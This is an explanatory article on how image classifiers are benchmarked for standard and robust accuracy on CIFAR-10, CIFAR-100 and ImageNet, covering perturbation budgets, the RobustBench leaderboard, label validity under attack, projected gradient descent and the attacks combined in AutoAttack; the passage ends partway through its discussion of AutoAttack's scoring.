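# Standard and robust accuracy: how image classifiers are benchmarked on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

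## What standard and robust accuracy measure

An image classifier gives a picture one label, such as airplane, frog or truck, from a fixed list. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. Small, deliberate changes to a picture can make such a network pick a wrong label, even when a person would not notice the changes. Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to build classifiers that better resist such changes, and they report the results as two percentages. *Standard accuracy*, which some papers call clean or natural accuracy, is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it labels correctly no matter how an attacker alters each image within set limits. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares robust classifiers with ordinary ones, describes this pair of numbers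 as the usual way to evaluate a new robust model.

### The test images

Standard and robust accuracy are both counts over a fixed set of images. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers on three such sets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers. CIFAR-10 has ten classes that don't overlap, and its test set contains exactly 1,000 images of each. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images, also 32 by 32 pixels, but 100 finer classes, such as maple, oak and willow, with 100 test images per class.

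ImageNet is much larger. The version in common use has more than 1.4 million images in 1,000 classes, according to ImageNet's download page. The images are full-resolution photographs, which researchers shrink to sizes they choose. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), for example, used 256 by 256 pixels, or 196,608 numbers per image, 64 times as many as in a CIFAR image. The ImageNet models on RobustBench take images at different resolutions.

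| Dataset | Classes | Image size | Training images | Images for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 × 32 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32 × 32 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | varies | 1,281,167 | 50,000 (the validation set) |

The last entry needs explaining, because ImageNet does have a separate test set of 100,000 images, whose labels are secret. The version in common use comes from an annual competition that started in 2010 and built on the larger, older ImageNet collection. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers released the test images without labels and scored the teams' predictions on a server, although they later published the labels for the 2010 edition. The secrecy was meant to prevent adaptive overfitting, in which researchers who repeatedly check their models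 against the same labels may end up choosing models that happen to suit those particular images. The 50,000 validation images never had that protection, but most publications report accuracy on them, according to *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). A recent example is *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026), which uses the validation images as its test set and sets aside 50,000 training images for validation. "Test accuracy" on ImageNet therefore nearly always means accuracy on the validation images, of which there are 50 per class.

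Both percentages count an image as correct only if the classifier's top answer matches the image's label. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 ImageNet test images by hand and found five labeling errors. A bigger problem is that one photograph often shows several of the 1,000 kinds of object, but its label names only one. The 2012 paper on co-adaptation says that even a human would probably have trouble getting close to a perfect score.

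### Adversarial examples and their limits

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that they could make a network misclassify an image by adding a change that people hardly perceive. They found the change by searching for whatever raised the network's error most. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described these inputs as ordinary examples plus "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". An *adversarial example* differs from a noisy photograph because its perturbation is chosen to cause an error, whereas noise is random.

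Such an attack is a meaningful test only if the attacker's changes are limited. Without limits, the attacker could replace a picture of a frog with a picture of a truck, and "truck" would then be the right answer. Researchers therefore specify a *threat model*, which states what changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows.

For the changes, they write the altered image as $x + \delta$, where $x$ is the original list of numbers and $\delta$ is the *perturbation*, the list of amounts added to each. A norm condenses $\delta$ into a single size. Two norms dominate:

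$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}$$

The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single colour value, and the l2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images. The set of allowed perturbations $\Delta$ contains every $\delta$ whose norm is at most $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), the *perturbation budget*. Researchers usually rescale colour values to run from 0 to 1, so budgets are often fractions. RobustBench uses 8/255 in the l-infinity norm for both CIFAR datasets, 4/255 for ImageNet, and 0.5 in the l2 norm for CIFAR.

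The two norms limit an attacker in different ways. Under an l-infinity budget of 8/255, the attacker may shift all 3,072 colour values at once, each by up to 8 steps out of 255, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Under an l2 budget of 0.5, all the values share the budget. The attacker can use it all to move one value by half the full range, or spread it evenly over the whole image and move each value by only about 2.3 steps out of 255.

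Researchers usually assume that the attacker has *white-box* access. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker may only be able to submit images and read the answers. Few real attackers have white-box access, but NIST explains that assuming it tests a system against the worst case. In practice, it lets the attacker compute the network's gradient, which shows for every colour value whether raising or lowering it brings the network closer to a mistake.

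### The two formulas

Let the test set contain $n$ images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$. For an image $x$ the classifier $f$ produces one score per class, $f(x)_c$, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The bracket $\mathbf{1}[\,\cdot\,]$ equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. Then

$$\text{standard accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_c f(x_i)_c = y_i\Big]$$

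$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\delta \in \Delta}\, \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_c f(x_i+\delta)_c = y_i\Big]$$

The only substantial difference is the minimum. It makes an image's term in the second formula 1 if the classifier is right for every $\delta$ in the allowed set, and 0 otherwise.

Robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy, because the budget always includes no change at all ($\delta = 0$). An image that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation therefore also counts as wrong for robust accuracy, even if some small perturbation would correct the mistake. Enlarging the budget only adds perturbations that the classifier must withstand, so it can lower robust accuracy but never raise it. With a budget of zero, the two formulas are the same.

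### Why the exact value is out of reach

Measuring standard accuracy takes one pass through the network per image. Finding the minimum in the second formula by checking every allowed version of an image is infeasible. Even counting only whole steps of 1/255, a budget of 8/255 gives each colour value up to 17 options, so a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 values, has up to about $10^{3780}$ versions.

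There are good reasons to doubt that any fast method can check all the inputs in a given range for networks in general. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) considers networks built from ReLU units, a common component that passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. It proves that deciding whether any input in a given range leads to a given kind of output is NP-complete, meaning that it belongs to a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method. The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition has the form "A or B or C". One ReLU unit can check one condition because, with 1 for true and 0 for false, $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - (A + B + C))$ equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. A fast method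 for checking networks would therefore also solve every such puzzle fast.

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) extends the argument to finding the worst perturbation when each input value has its own lower and upper limit, as it does under an l-infinity budget. Approximating the answer may not help much either. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of roughly $\ln n$ of the smallest harmful perturbation in a network of $n$ units. That theorem applies to the leaderboards only indirectly, because it concerns the l1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), which they do not use.

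All these results concern the worst case, and particular networks can be easier. Katz and colleagues proved properties of prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each, although a naive case-by-case check could have involved up to $2^{300}$ cases. Image classifiers are far larger, and Croce and colleagues note that exact methods do not scale to them.

So researchers bracket the value. From above they use an attack, a search for a harmful perturbation. When the search succeeds, the matter is closed for that image, and anyone can confirm it by running the altered image through the network. When it fails, the image may be safe or the search may have been too weak. The share of images that survive an attack is therefore an *upper bound* on robust accuracy. From below they use a certificate, a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the answer for a given image. Certification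 methods err in the cautious direction and fail to certify some images that are in fact safe, so the certified share is a *lower bound*:

$$\text{certified share} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{share surviving an attack}$$

For one small network on RobustBench, the provable robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 32.24%, and the accuracy under attack is 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy lies between these figures, which differ by 0.4 points, or 40 images in 10,000. Croce and colleagues observe that certified accuracy often falls far below the true value, especially for networks not trained for certification, and their leaderboard measures only upper bounds. The robust accuracy reported in a paper is usually the share of images that the network still classified correctly under one particular attack.

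The search for the worst perturbation also lies behind the most widely studied defence, *adversarial training*. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters $\theta$ to make its loss $L$, a measure of how wrong its answers are, small on average over the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

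$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the perturbation that most increases the current network's loss, and the outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the network to reduce its loss on those perturbed images. If the inner problem could be solved exactly, a small enough loss would guarantee robustness. Mądry and colleagues approximated the solution with repeated gradient steps. To test the approximation, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This suggests that the approximation is good, but it does not rule out a worse perturbation elsewhere. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against their own strongest attack, and RobustBench, which uses a different set of attacks, lists the paper's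 model at 44.04%.

### Ten thousand images, counted

RobustBench lists one CIFAR-10 model with 93.60% standard accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. On the 10,000 test images, that means it classifies 9,360 correctly without an attack and 7,528 correctly under attack. The model is a large adversarially trained network that was later modified, and its robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks run in sequence.

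The model classifies 9,360 of the untouched images correctly and 640 incorrectly. For 1,832 of those 9,360, AutoAttack finds a perturbation within the budget that leaves the image nearly identical but makes the model misclassify it. It finds no such perturbation for the remaining 7,528.

Nobody has proved that the images that survive AutoAttack are safe. A stronger attack, aimed at the same model's design, lowers its score to 73.10%, or 7,310 images. At least 218 of the images that survived AutoAttack therefore had a harmful perturbation within the budget all along.

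| Model and attack | Wrong from the start | Right until attacked | Survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example model, AutoAttack | 640 | 1,832 | 7,528 |
| Example model, stronger attack | 640 | 2,050 | 7,310 |
| Small network with a certificate, AutoAttack | 5,527 | 1,209 | 3,264 |
| Standardly trained model, AutoAttack | 522 | 9,478 | 0 |

Robust accuracy is calculated over all 10,000 test images, so it counts both the images a model misclassifies without an attack and those it misclassifies only under attack. The attack makes the small network with the certificate misclassify only 1,209 more images, fewer than for the example model. Its robust accuracy is still less than half as high, because it misclassifies more than half of the test set without an attack. The standardly trained model, which has no defence, has the highest standard accuracy of the three, 94.78%, but under attack it misclassifies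 every image it had classified correctly.

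## How large a perturbation is allowed, and whether the label survives it

A classifier's robust accuracy depends on the perturbation budget. The conventional budgets, which RobustBench uses, are 8/255 in the l-infinity norm or 0.5 in the l2 norm on the two CIFAR datasets, and 4/255 in the l-infinity norm on ImageNet.

### Where the budgets come from

Croce and colleagues took these values from earlier papers. They justify them by arguing that a perturbation within such a budget should not change the true label of an ordinary test image. Robust accuracy depends on this assumption because it is always computed against the original label. If a perturbation turned an image of a frog into an image of a bird, a classifier that answered "bird" would be right but would still be counted as wrong.

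Earlier papers used different budgets, so a robust accuracy quoted without its budget means very little. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, by Dong, Fu and colleagues, lists the budgets that various defences were designed for. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained their network against 8/255. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on ordinary images against accuracy on attacked ones, used 0.031, which is 8/255 rounded. Another CIFAR-10 defence, one with a mathematical guarantee, was designed for only 2/255. Three ImageNet defences were designed for 16/255, four times what RobustBench now allows for that dataset.

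Researchers often call these perturbations imperceptible, which is a stricter condition than leaving the label unchanged, since a picture of a frog covered in visible grain still shows a frog. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which 330 people had to tell perturbed images from untouched ones. The researchers showed participants what to look for by using a change of 8/255 as an example of a highly perturbed image.

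Attack code can also fail to enforce the perturbation budget. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) examined an attack that had reportedly reduced the accuracy of Fort's own defence to nearly zero. Each round of the attack limited its change to 8/255, but measured it from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The changes therefore added up to about 16/255 after two rounds and 24/255 after three, and could reach 160/255 after the default 20. The attack's creators acknowledged the mistake. With the limit applied correctly, Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, although for a stronger version of the defence than the one first attacked.

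### Comparing budgets

An l-infinity budget can be converted into l2 terms. The longest perturbation it allows moves every one of the image's $d$ colour values by the full $\varepsilon$, so its l2 length is

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon^2 + \dots + \varepsilon^2} = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}.$$

If a perturbation changes each of an image's $d$ values by at most $\epsilon$, its $\ell_2$ norm is at most $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. For a CIFAR image, $d = 32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$, so a budget of 8/255 allows an $\ell_2$ norm of up to about 1.74. An ImageNet model that takes 224 by 224 pixels receives 150,528 values, so a budget of 4/255 allows up to about 6.1.

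| Budget | Image size | Longest l2 length | Most that one value can move | Movement if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 32 × 32 | 1.74 | 8 steps | 8 steps |
| l2, 0.5 | 32 × 32 | 0.50 | 127.5 steps | 2.3 steps |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 224 × 224 | 6.1 | 4 steps | 4 steps |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 384 × 384 | 10.4 | 4 steps | 4 steps |

(One step is 1/255 of the full range.)

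Neither of the two CIFAR budgets contains the other. The l-infinity attacker can move an image more than three times as far in l2 distance, but the l2 attacker can change any group of fewer than 254 values by more than the l-infinity limit of 8 steps each. The ImageNet budget is half as large per value as CIFAR's l-infinity budget, but it allows a larger total change in l2 distance.

The last two rows show a difficulty in comparing models on the ImageNet leaderboard. Models resize and crop photographs differently before classifying them, and RobustBench applies the perturbation budget to the resulting input, whatever its size. At 384 by 384 pixels, the attacker controls almost three times as many values as at 224 by 224. The larger input also gives the model more detail, so it may help either side. Croce and colleagues concede that this makes the attacker's search space "not fully comparable"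 between models, but they accept any resolution as a design choice, like the network's architecture. They keep the limit at 4/255 for all models because an l-infinity limit applies to each value separately.

A fixed limit on a perturbation's l2 length allows less change per value as the image grows. Dong and colleagues therefore divided the l2 length by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values in the image, which gives a kind of average change per value. Their ImageNet limit on this scale, $\sqrt{0.001}$, corresponds to about 8 steps out of 255 at any resolution.

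### Accuracy as a curve

Any single budget also throws information away. At 8/255, an image that gives way after a change of 1/255 and one that holds out until 7/255 both count as failures. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend plotting accuracy against the budget. For each test image they search for the smallest budget $r_i$ at which a given attack succeeds, with $r_i = 0$ if the model is wrong from the start. The height of the curve at budget $\varepsilon$ is then

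$$\text{accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[r_i > \varepsilon\big].$$

The curve starts at standard accuracy and can only fall. Leaderboards report its starting point and one other point.

Which of two models is more accurate can depend on the perturbation budget. In these tests, the network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of images correctly with no attack, compared with 84.9% for TRADES. Under an attack that takes repeated gradient steps with a budget of 8/255, TRADES led by 56.8% to 48.3%. It was still ahead at a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, but behind again at 0.15. This second reversal matters less than the first, because a budget of 0.15 lets every colour value move by up to 38 steps, and it is doubtful that the original label still fits an image changed that much.

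### When the attack changes the label

The label can already change at 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, wanted to know why the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely exceeded 70% when standard accuracy was close to 100%. They first asked whether larger networks and more data would close the gap. To find out, they adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on between 5 and 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the networks' loss under attack. For artificial images as good as real ones, it reads

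$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but the 0.48 remains. The researchers also fitted a straight line relating loss to accuracy, $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$, which turns a loss of 0.48 into an accuracy of about 90%. Even reaching human performance would, by their estimate, take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

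This ceiling is an extrapolation, 16 points above the 73.71% that the best network they trained reached against AutoAttack. It also depends on the choice of formula. A more flexible formula that they fitted to the same experiments levels off at a loss of 0.52, which the same line converts to about 87%.

The second half of the study examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that the best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then classified the originals. On average, they got about 64% of the attacked images right, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the originals. If people would get all of the other 7,371 attacked images right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4 got 44% of the 2,629 right,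 which gives 85.31% on the same assumption.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four classified it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, and some of these pictures clearly show an animal or object of the wrong class. The rest were too unclear to recognise. Leaving out the invalid images changes the scores considerably:

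| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Estimated human average | 90.46% | 96.46% |

If a perturbation within the budget changes the class people see in an image, a classifier that always agrees with people will fail the robustness test on that image, because the test still counts the original label as correct. Perfect robust accuracy on such images would be a sign that the classifier disagrees with people.

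Three members of one research group are a small sample, as the paper points out. The human figure is also probably too high, because an attack designed to fool people rather than the network might have done more damage, and nobody checked whether people could recognise the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right. However, the attack did not cause all the human errors. The people averaged about 950 errors on the 2,629 attacked images, and their imperfect results on the originals imply that 300 to 400 of these would have happened anyway. The corrected score of 79.49% can't be compared with other models' ordinary scores, because the excluded images are all ones that this network got wrong.

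Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, had earlier estimated the ceiling in another way. They used a dataset in which many people had labelled each CIFAR-10 test image, and gave every image an uncertainty score of one, minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. An image scores 0 if everybody chose the official label and 1 if another label was equally popular. The images that the leading robust classifiers got wrong had an average score between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for all the test images. An attacker can cause an error on any image that is within the perturbation budget of a misclassified one, so Zhang and Evans searched for a set of images that had an average score of at least 0.17, covered at least 8% of the data and had as few other images as possible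 within that budget. From this they estimated that a classifier with at least 8% standard error can reach a robust accuracy of at most about 82% at 8/255. Without the condition on the average score, the estimate was 90%. The search was approximate and may have missed a better set, in which case the true limit is higher. The limit also does not apply to classifiers with a standard error below 8%, such as the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues, which had 6.3%.

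There is little later evidence that perturbations of 8/255 change the label. Fort showed a lecture audience two images altered by an attack that stayed within this limit, along with a short list of possible classes. The audience, like the model, mostly took a house for a road and a sea for a mountain. Two images and an informal poll can't establish how common this is, but the attack was made against a different kind of model. The problem may grow as models improve, since Bartoldson and colleagues cite an earlier finding that perturbations made against robust networks fool people more easily than those made against ordinary ones.

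A robust network and a person may both be fooled by the same altered image and still place the boundary between two classes differently. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four ImageNet networks trained against perturbations of 4/255. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the networks confidently gave different answers, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each network agreed with people about half the time, but an average of half follows from the design, because exactly one of the two networks can match a person's choice on each picture. Another 17 robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, whereas participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

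### The objection that the attacks are easy to detect

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argued in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255 alters images so strongly that a simple program can detect the attack, which would make it harmless in practice. Their detector used a Fourier transform to separate each image into coarse and fine patterns, then a standard classification method to decide whether the image had been altered. They counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network and escaped the detector.

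On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled Lorenz and colleagues' undefended network every time, but the best version of the detector that looked only at the images caught every attacked image. The same detector missed 53% of the images altered by DeepFool and 43% of those altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack, two methods that search for the smallest change that fools the network. Detection was also easier on larger images. The detector missed 11% of AutoAttack's images on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and 4% at 64 by 64. They concluded that results on small images do not carry over to larger ones, and that such a harsh test could discourage work on defences that would be useful in practice.

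The experiment did not test an attacker who knows about the detector. RobustBench assumes that the attacker knows the whole system, which would include any detector. Dong and colleagues note that attacks designed for specific defences have repeatedly broken them, and cite work including a 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner on bypassing ten detection methods. If the test contained equal numbers of altered and unaltered images, the detector's reported scores imply that it also flagged roughly 8% of the unaltered ones. Lorenz and colleagues attacked only networks without any defence, whereas RobustBench mostly ranks adversarially trained ones.

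Their complaint about harshness is harder to dismiss, because a defence that withstands only very small perturbations scores close to zero at 8/255, although a curve of accuracy against perturbation size would show its benefit. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares many properties of image classifiers, AutoAttack pushed nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, so its results barely distinguished them. The study cites Lorenz and colleagues and uses weaker attacks for its main comparison, but also reports AutoAttack results because the field relies on them. Croce and colleagues themselves describe robustness to small norm-limited changes as necessary but not sufficient.

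### Robustness to other kinds of change

A model that withstands one kind of perturbation may be nearly defenceless against another. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the DiffPure defence, reprints results that Laidlaw and colleagues published in 2021 for CIFAR-10 networks that shared an architecture. Each network was trained against one kind of attack and then tested against three. One of the three attacks, StAdv, distorts the image slightly by shifting pixels instead of changing their colours.

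| Trained against | Standard accuracy | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 1.0 | StAdv, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| l2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| StAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |

The network trained against l-infinity attacks keeps 49.0% accuracy under l-infinity attack, 19.2% under l2 and 4.8% under spatial distortion. The l2 budget here is 1.0, and accuracy would probably fall less at RobustBench's budget of 0.5. Dong and colleagues had reported that adversarial training against l-infinity attacks carries over to l2. The two findings are compatible, because 19.2% is far better than no defence: an ordinary CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench scores 0% even at the smaller l2 budget.

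Robustness transfers unevenly between the two norms, and geometry partly explains why. With an l2 budget of 1.0, an attacker can change any group of fewer than 1,016 colour values, about a third of the image, by more than 8/255 each. Training only against l-infinity attacks never exposes a network to such changes. Spatial distortion differs even more from both kinds of perturbation, because shifting an edge by a fraction of a pixel can change the colour values along it by large amounts while the picture looks almost the same to a person.

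Training can cover several kinds of change at once, but this can lower accuracy against one of them. A network that Laidlaw and colleagues trained against a broader class of perturbations scored 30.2%, 34.9% and 46.4% on the same three attacks, with a standard accuracy of 82.4%. On an l-infinity leaderboard, it would score almost 19 points below the network in the first row, although its lowest accuracy across the three attacks is six times as high.

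## How an attack becomes a robust accuracy score

Two attacks with the same perturbation budget can give the same classifier very different robust accuracies, because one may search the allowed perturbations better than the other. Most attacks used for published scores are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD).

### Projected gradient descent

PGD starts from the original image or from a random point within the budget, and changes the image in small steps. Each step follows the gradient, moving the image in the direction that raises the network's loss. If the result lies outside the allowed set, the attack replaces it with the nearest image inside. Under an l-infinity budget, the rule for step $k$ is

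$$x^{(k+1)} = P\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $y$ the correct label and $P$ the projection back into the allowed set. The sign keeps only the direction for each colour value, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the full step. An l2 attack instead uses the gradient itself, scaled to length 1.

If a colour value is 120, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2, all in units of 1/255, and raising the value keeps increasing the loss, the attack moves it to 122, 124, 126 and then 128. The next step would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. The attack adjusts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image this way at the same time, and any of them may reverse direction when its gradient changes sign.

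Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after the last step. Each step takes one forward pass, which computes the network's scores, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. A hundred steps on 10,000 images take two million passes, compared with 10,000 for standard accuracy. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues needs much less computation because it takes only one step, but it is also a much weaker attack.

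### The loss that the attack climbs

The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is also the usual loss for training. If the network gives the classes the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, it converts them into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability:

$$\text{CE} = -\log p_y, \qquad p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

When $p_y$, the probability the network gives the correct class, is almost 1, the loss is almost flat. For example, if the network gives three classes scores of 10, 6 and 2, and the first class is correct, then $p_y$ is about 0.98 and the gradient is small but usable. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the network's answer for any image, but it lowers the probabilities of the two wrong classes to about $10^{-174}$ and less. The number format that networks commonly use can't represent positive numbers below about $10^{-45}$,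 so the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, and the attack doesn't change the image.

Carlini and Wagner's loss avoids the probabilities. It subtracts the correct class's score from the highest wrong one, $-z_y + \max_{i \ne y} z_i$, and is positive exactly when the network is wrong. It still grows and shrinks with the scores, however, so an extreme rescaling could in principle cause trouble here too. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. ("Logits" is another name for the scores.)

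$$\text{DLR} = \frac{w - z_y}{t_1 - t_3}$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, $w$ is the highest score of any wrong class, and $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by the same positive constant doesn't change the loss, because the constant cancels between the numerator and denominator. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change it either, because both are differences between scores. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two scores are 6 and 2, the loss is $(6-10)/(10-2) = -0.5$, and it is still $-0.5$ if the scores are 1,000, 600 and 200.

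When Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues using the cross-entropy loss, almost every entry of the gradient was zero. On the full test set, the network kept 79.67% accuracy under this attack, close to its standard accuracy of 81.30%, but only 41.16% when the attack used a version of the DLR loss. Dividing the network's scores by a large constant also made the cross-entropy attack far more effective.

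### One network, nine scores

Croce and Hein also ran PGD on dozens of published defences with three losses and three step sizes, always with 100 iterations and five restarts. For one of two CIFAR-10 networks by Wang and Zhang, which has a standard accuracy of 92.82%, they measured these robust accuracies at a budget $\varepsilon$ of 8/255:

| Loss | Step size ε/10 | Step size ε/4 | Step size 2ε |
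|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 69.63% | 69.10% | 61.03% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 66.49% | 65.86% | 56.71% |
| DLR | 54.84% | 49.01% | 35.15% |

An evaluator who chose cross-entropy and a small step would have reported nearly twice the robust accuracy of one who chose DLR and a large step. Even the lowest figure is too high, since AutoAttack reduces this network's robust accuracy to 26.93%.

On the network of Mądry and colleagues, the same nine settings give robust accuracies between 44.83% and 48.13%. The largest step size works worst on this network for every loss, whereas it works best on Wang and Zhang's. Croce and Hein suspect that defences like Wang and Zhang's distort the loss so much that following its slope doesn't help the attack. A step of twice the budget moves most colour values from one end of their allowed range to the other, so the attack resembles a random search with some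 guidance.

More iterations do not make up for a poor step size. In runs of 1,000 iterations on two well-known defences, the loss levelled off early for all but the smallest step sizes, and the final loss for those was no better. Using PGD with 1,000 iterations is therefore weak evidence that an attack was strong.

An attack can also be restarted from new random points. An image counts as misclassified if any restart succeeds, so adding restarts can lower the robust accuracy score but never raise it. If the total number of passes is fixed, though, each added restart leaves fewer steps for the others.

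### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that evaluators wouldn't have to tune it. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically with two attacks that work on other principles.

The self-adjusting version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of twice the budget so that it can move quickly through the allowed set. It can halve the step at fixed checkpoints, which in a 100-iteration run fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It does so if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far and searches more finely. Each move also keeps a quarter of the previous one as momentum, which steadies the search while the steps are large.

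Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with the fixed-step version that most often performed best across their l-infinity models. Auto-PGD lowered average robust accuracy from 54.84% to 54.00% with the cross-entropy loss and from 50.47% to 48.53% with the DLR loss. On average, changing the loss made a larger difference than automating the step size.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy and then with a targeted form of DLR, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class. It targets each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. Targeting particular classes usually works better than trying to cause any error. For Kim and Wang's CIFAR-10 network, it lowered robust accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%.

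The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction, instead of the highest loss within the budget. It approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class by a flat surface and moves the image towards it. The attack succeeds if the perturbation it finds is within the budget. FAB uses gradients of the class scores, so a flat cross-entropy loss does not stop it. AutoAttack again uses the targeted version with nine target classes, because the untargeted version needs gradients for every class, which takes too much computation with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 or the 1,000 of ImageNet.

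Square Attack is a black-box attack that uses no gradients. It changes randomly chosen square patches of the image and keeps a change if the resulting scores show that the network is closer to a mistake. AutoAttack runs it for up to 5,000 tries per image.

### Why all four must fail

One successful attack is enough to show that an image is not robust. Let $s_{a,i}$ be 1 if image $i$ survives attack $a$ and 0 if it does not. AutoAttack's score is the left-hand side of

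$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{a}\, s_{a,i} \;\le\; \min_{a}\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{a,i}.$$

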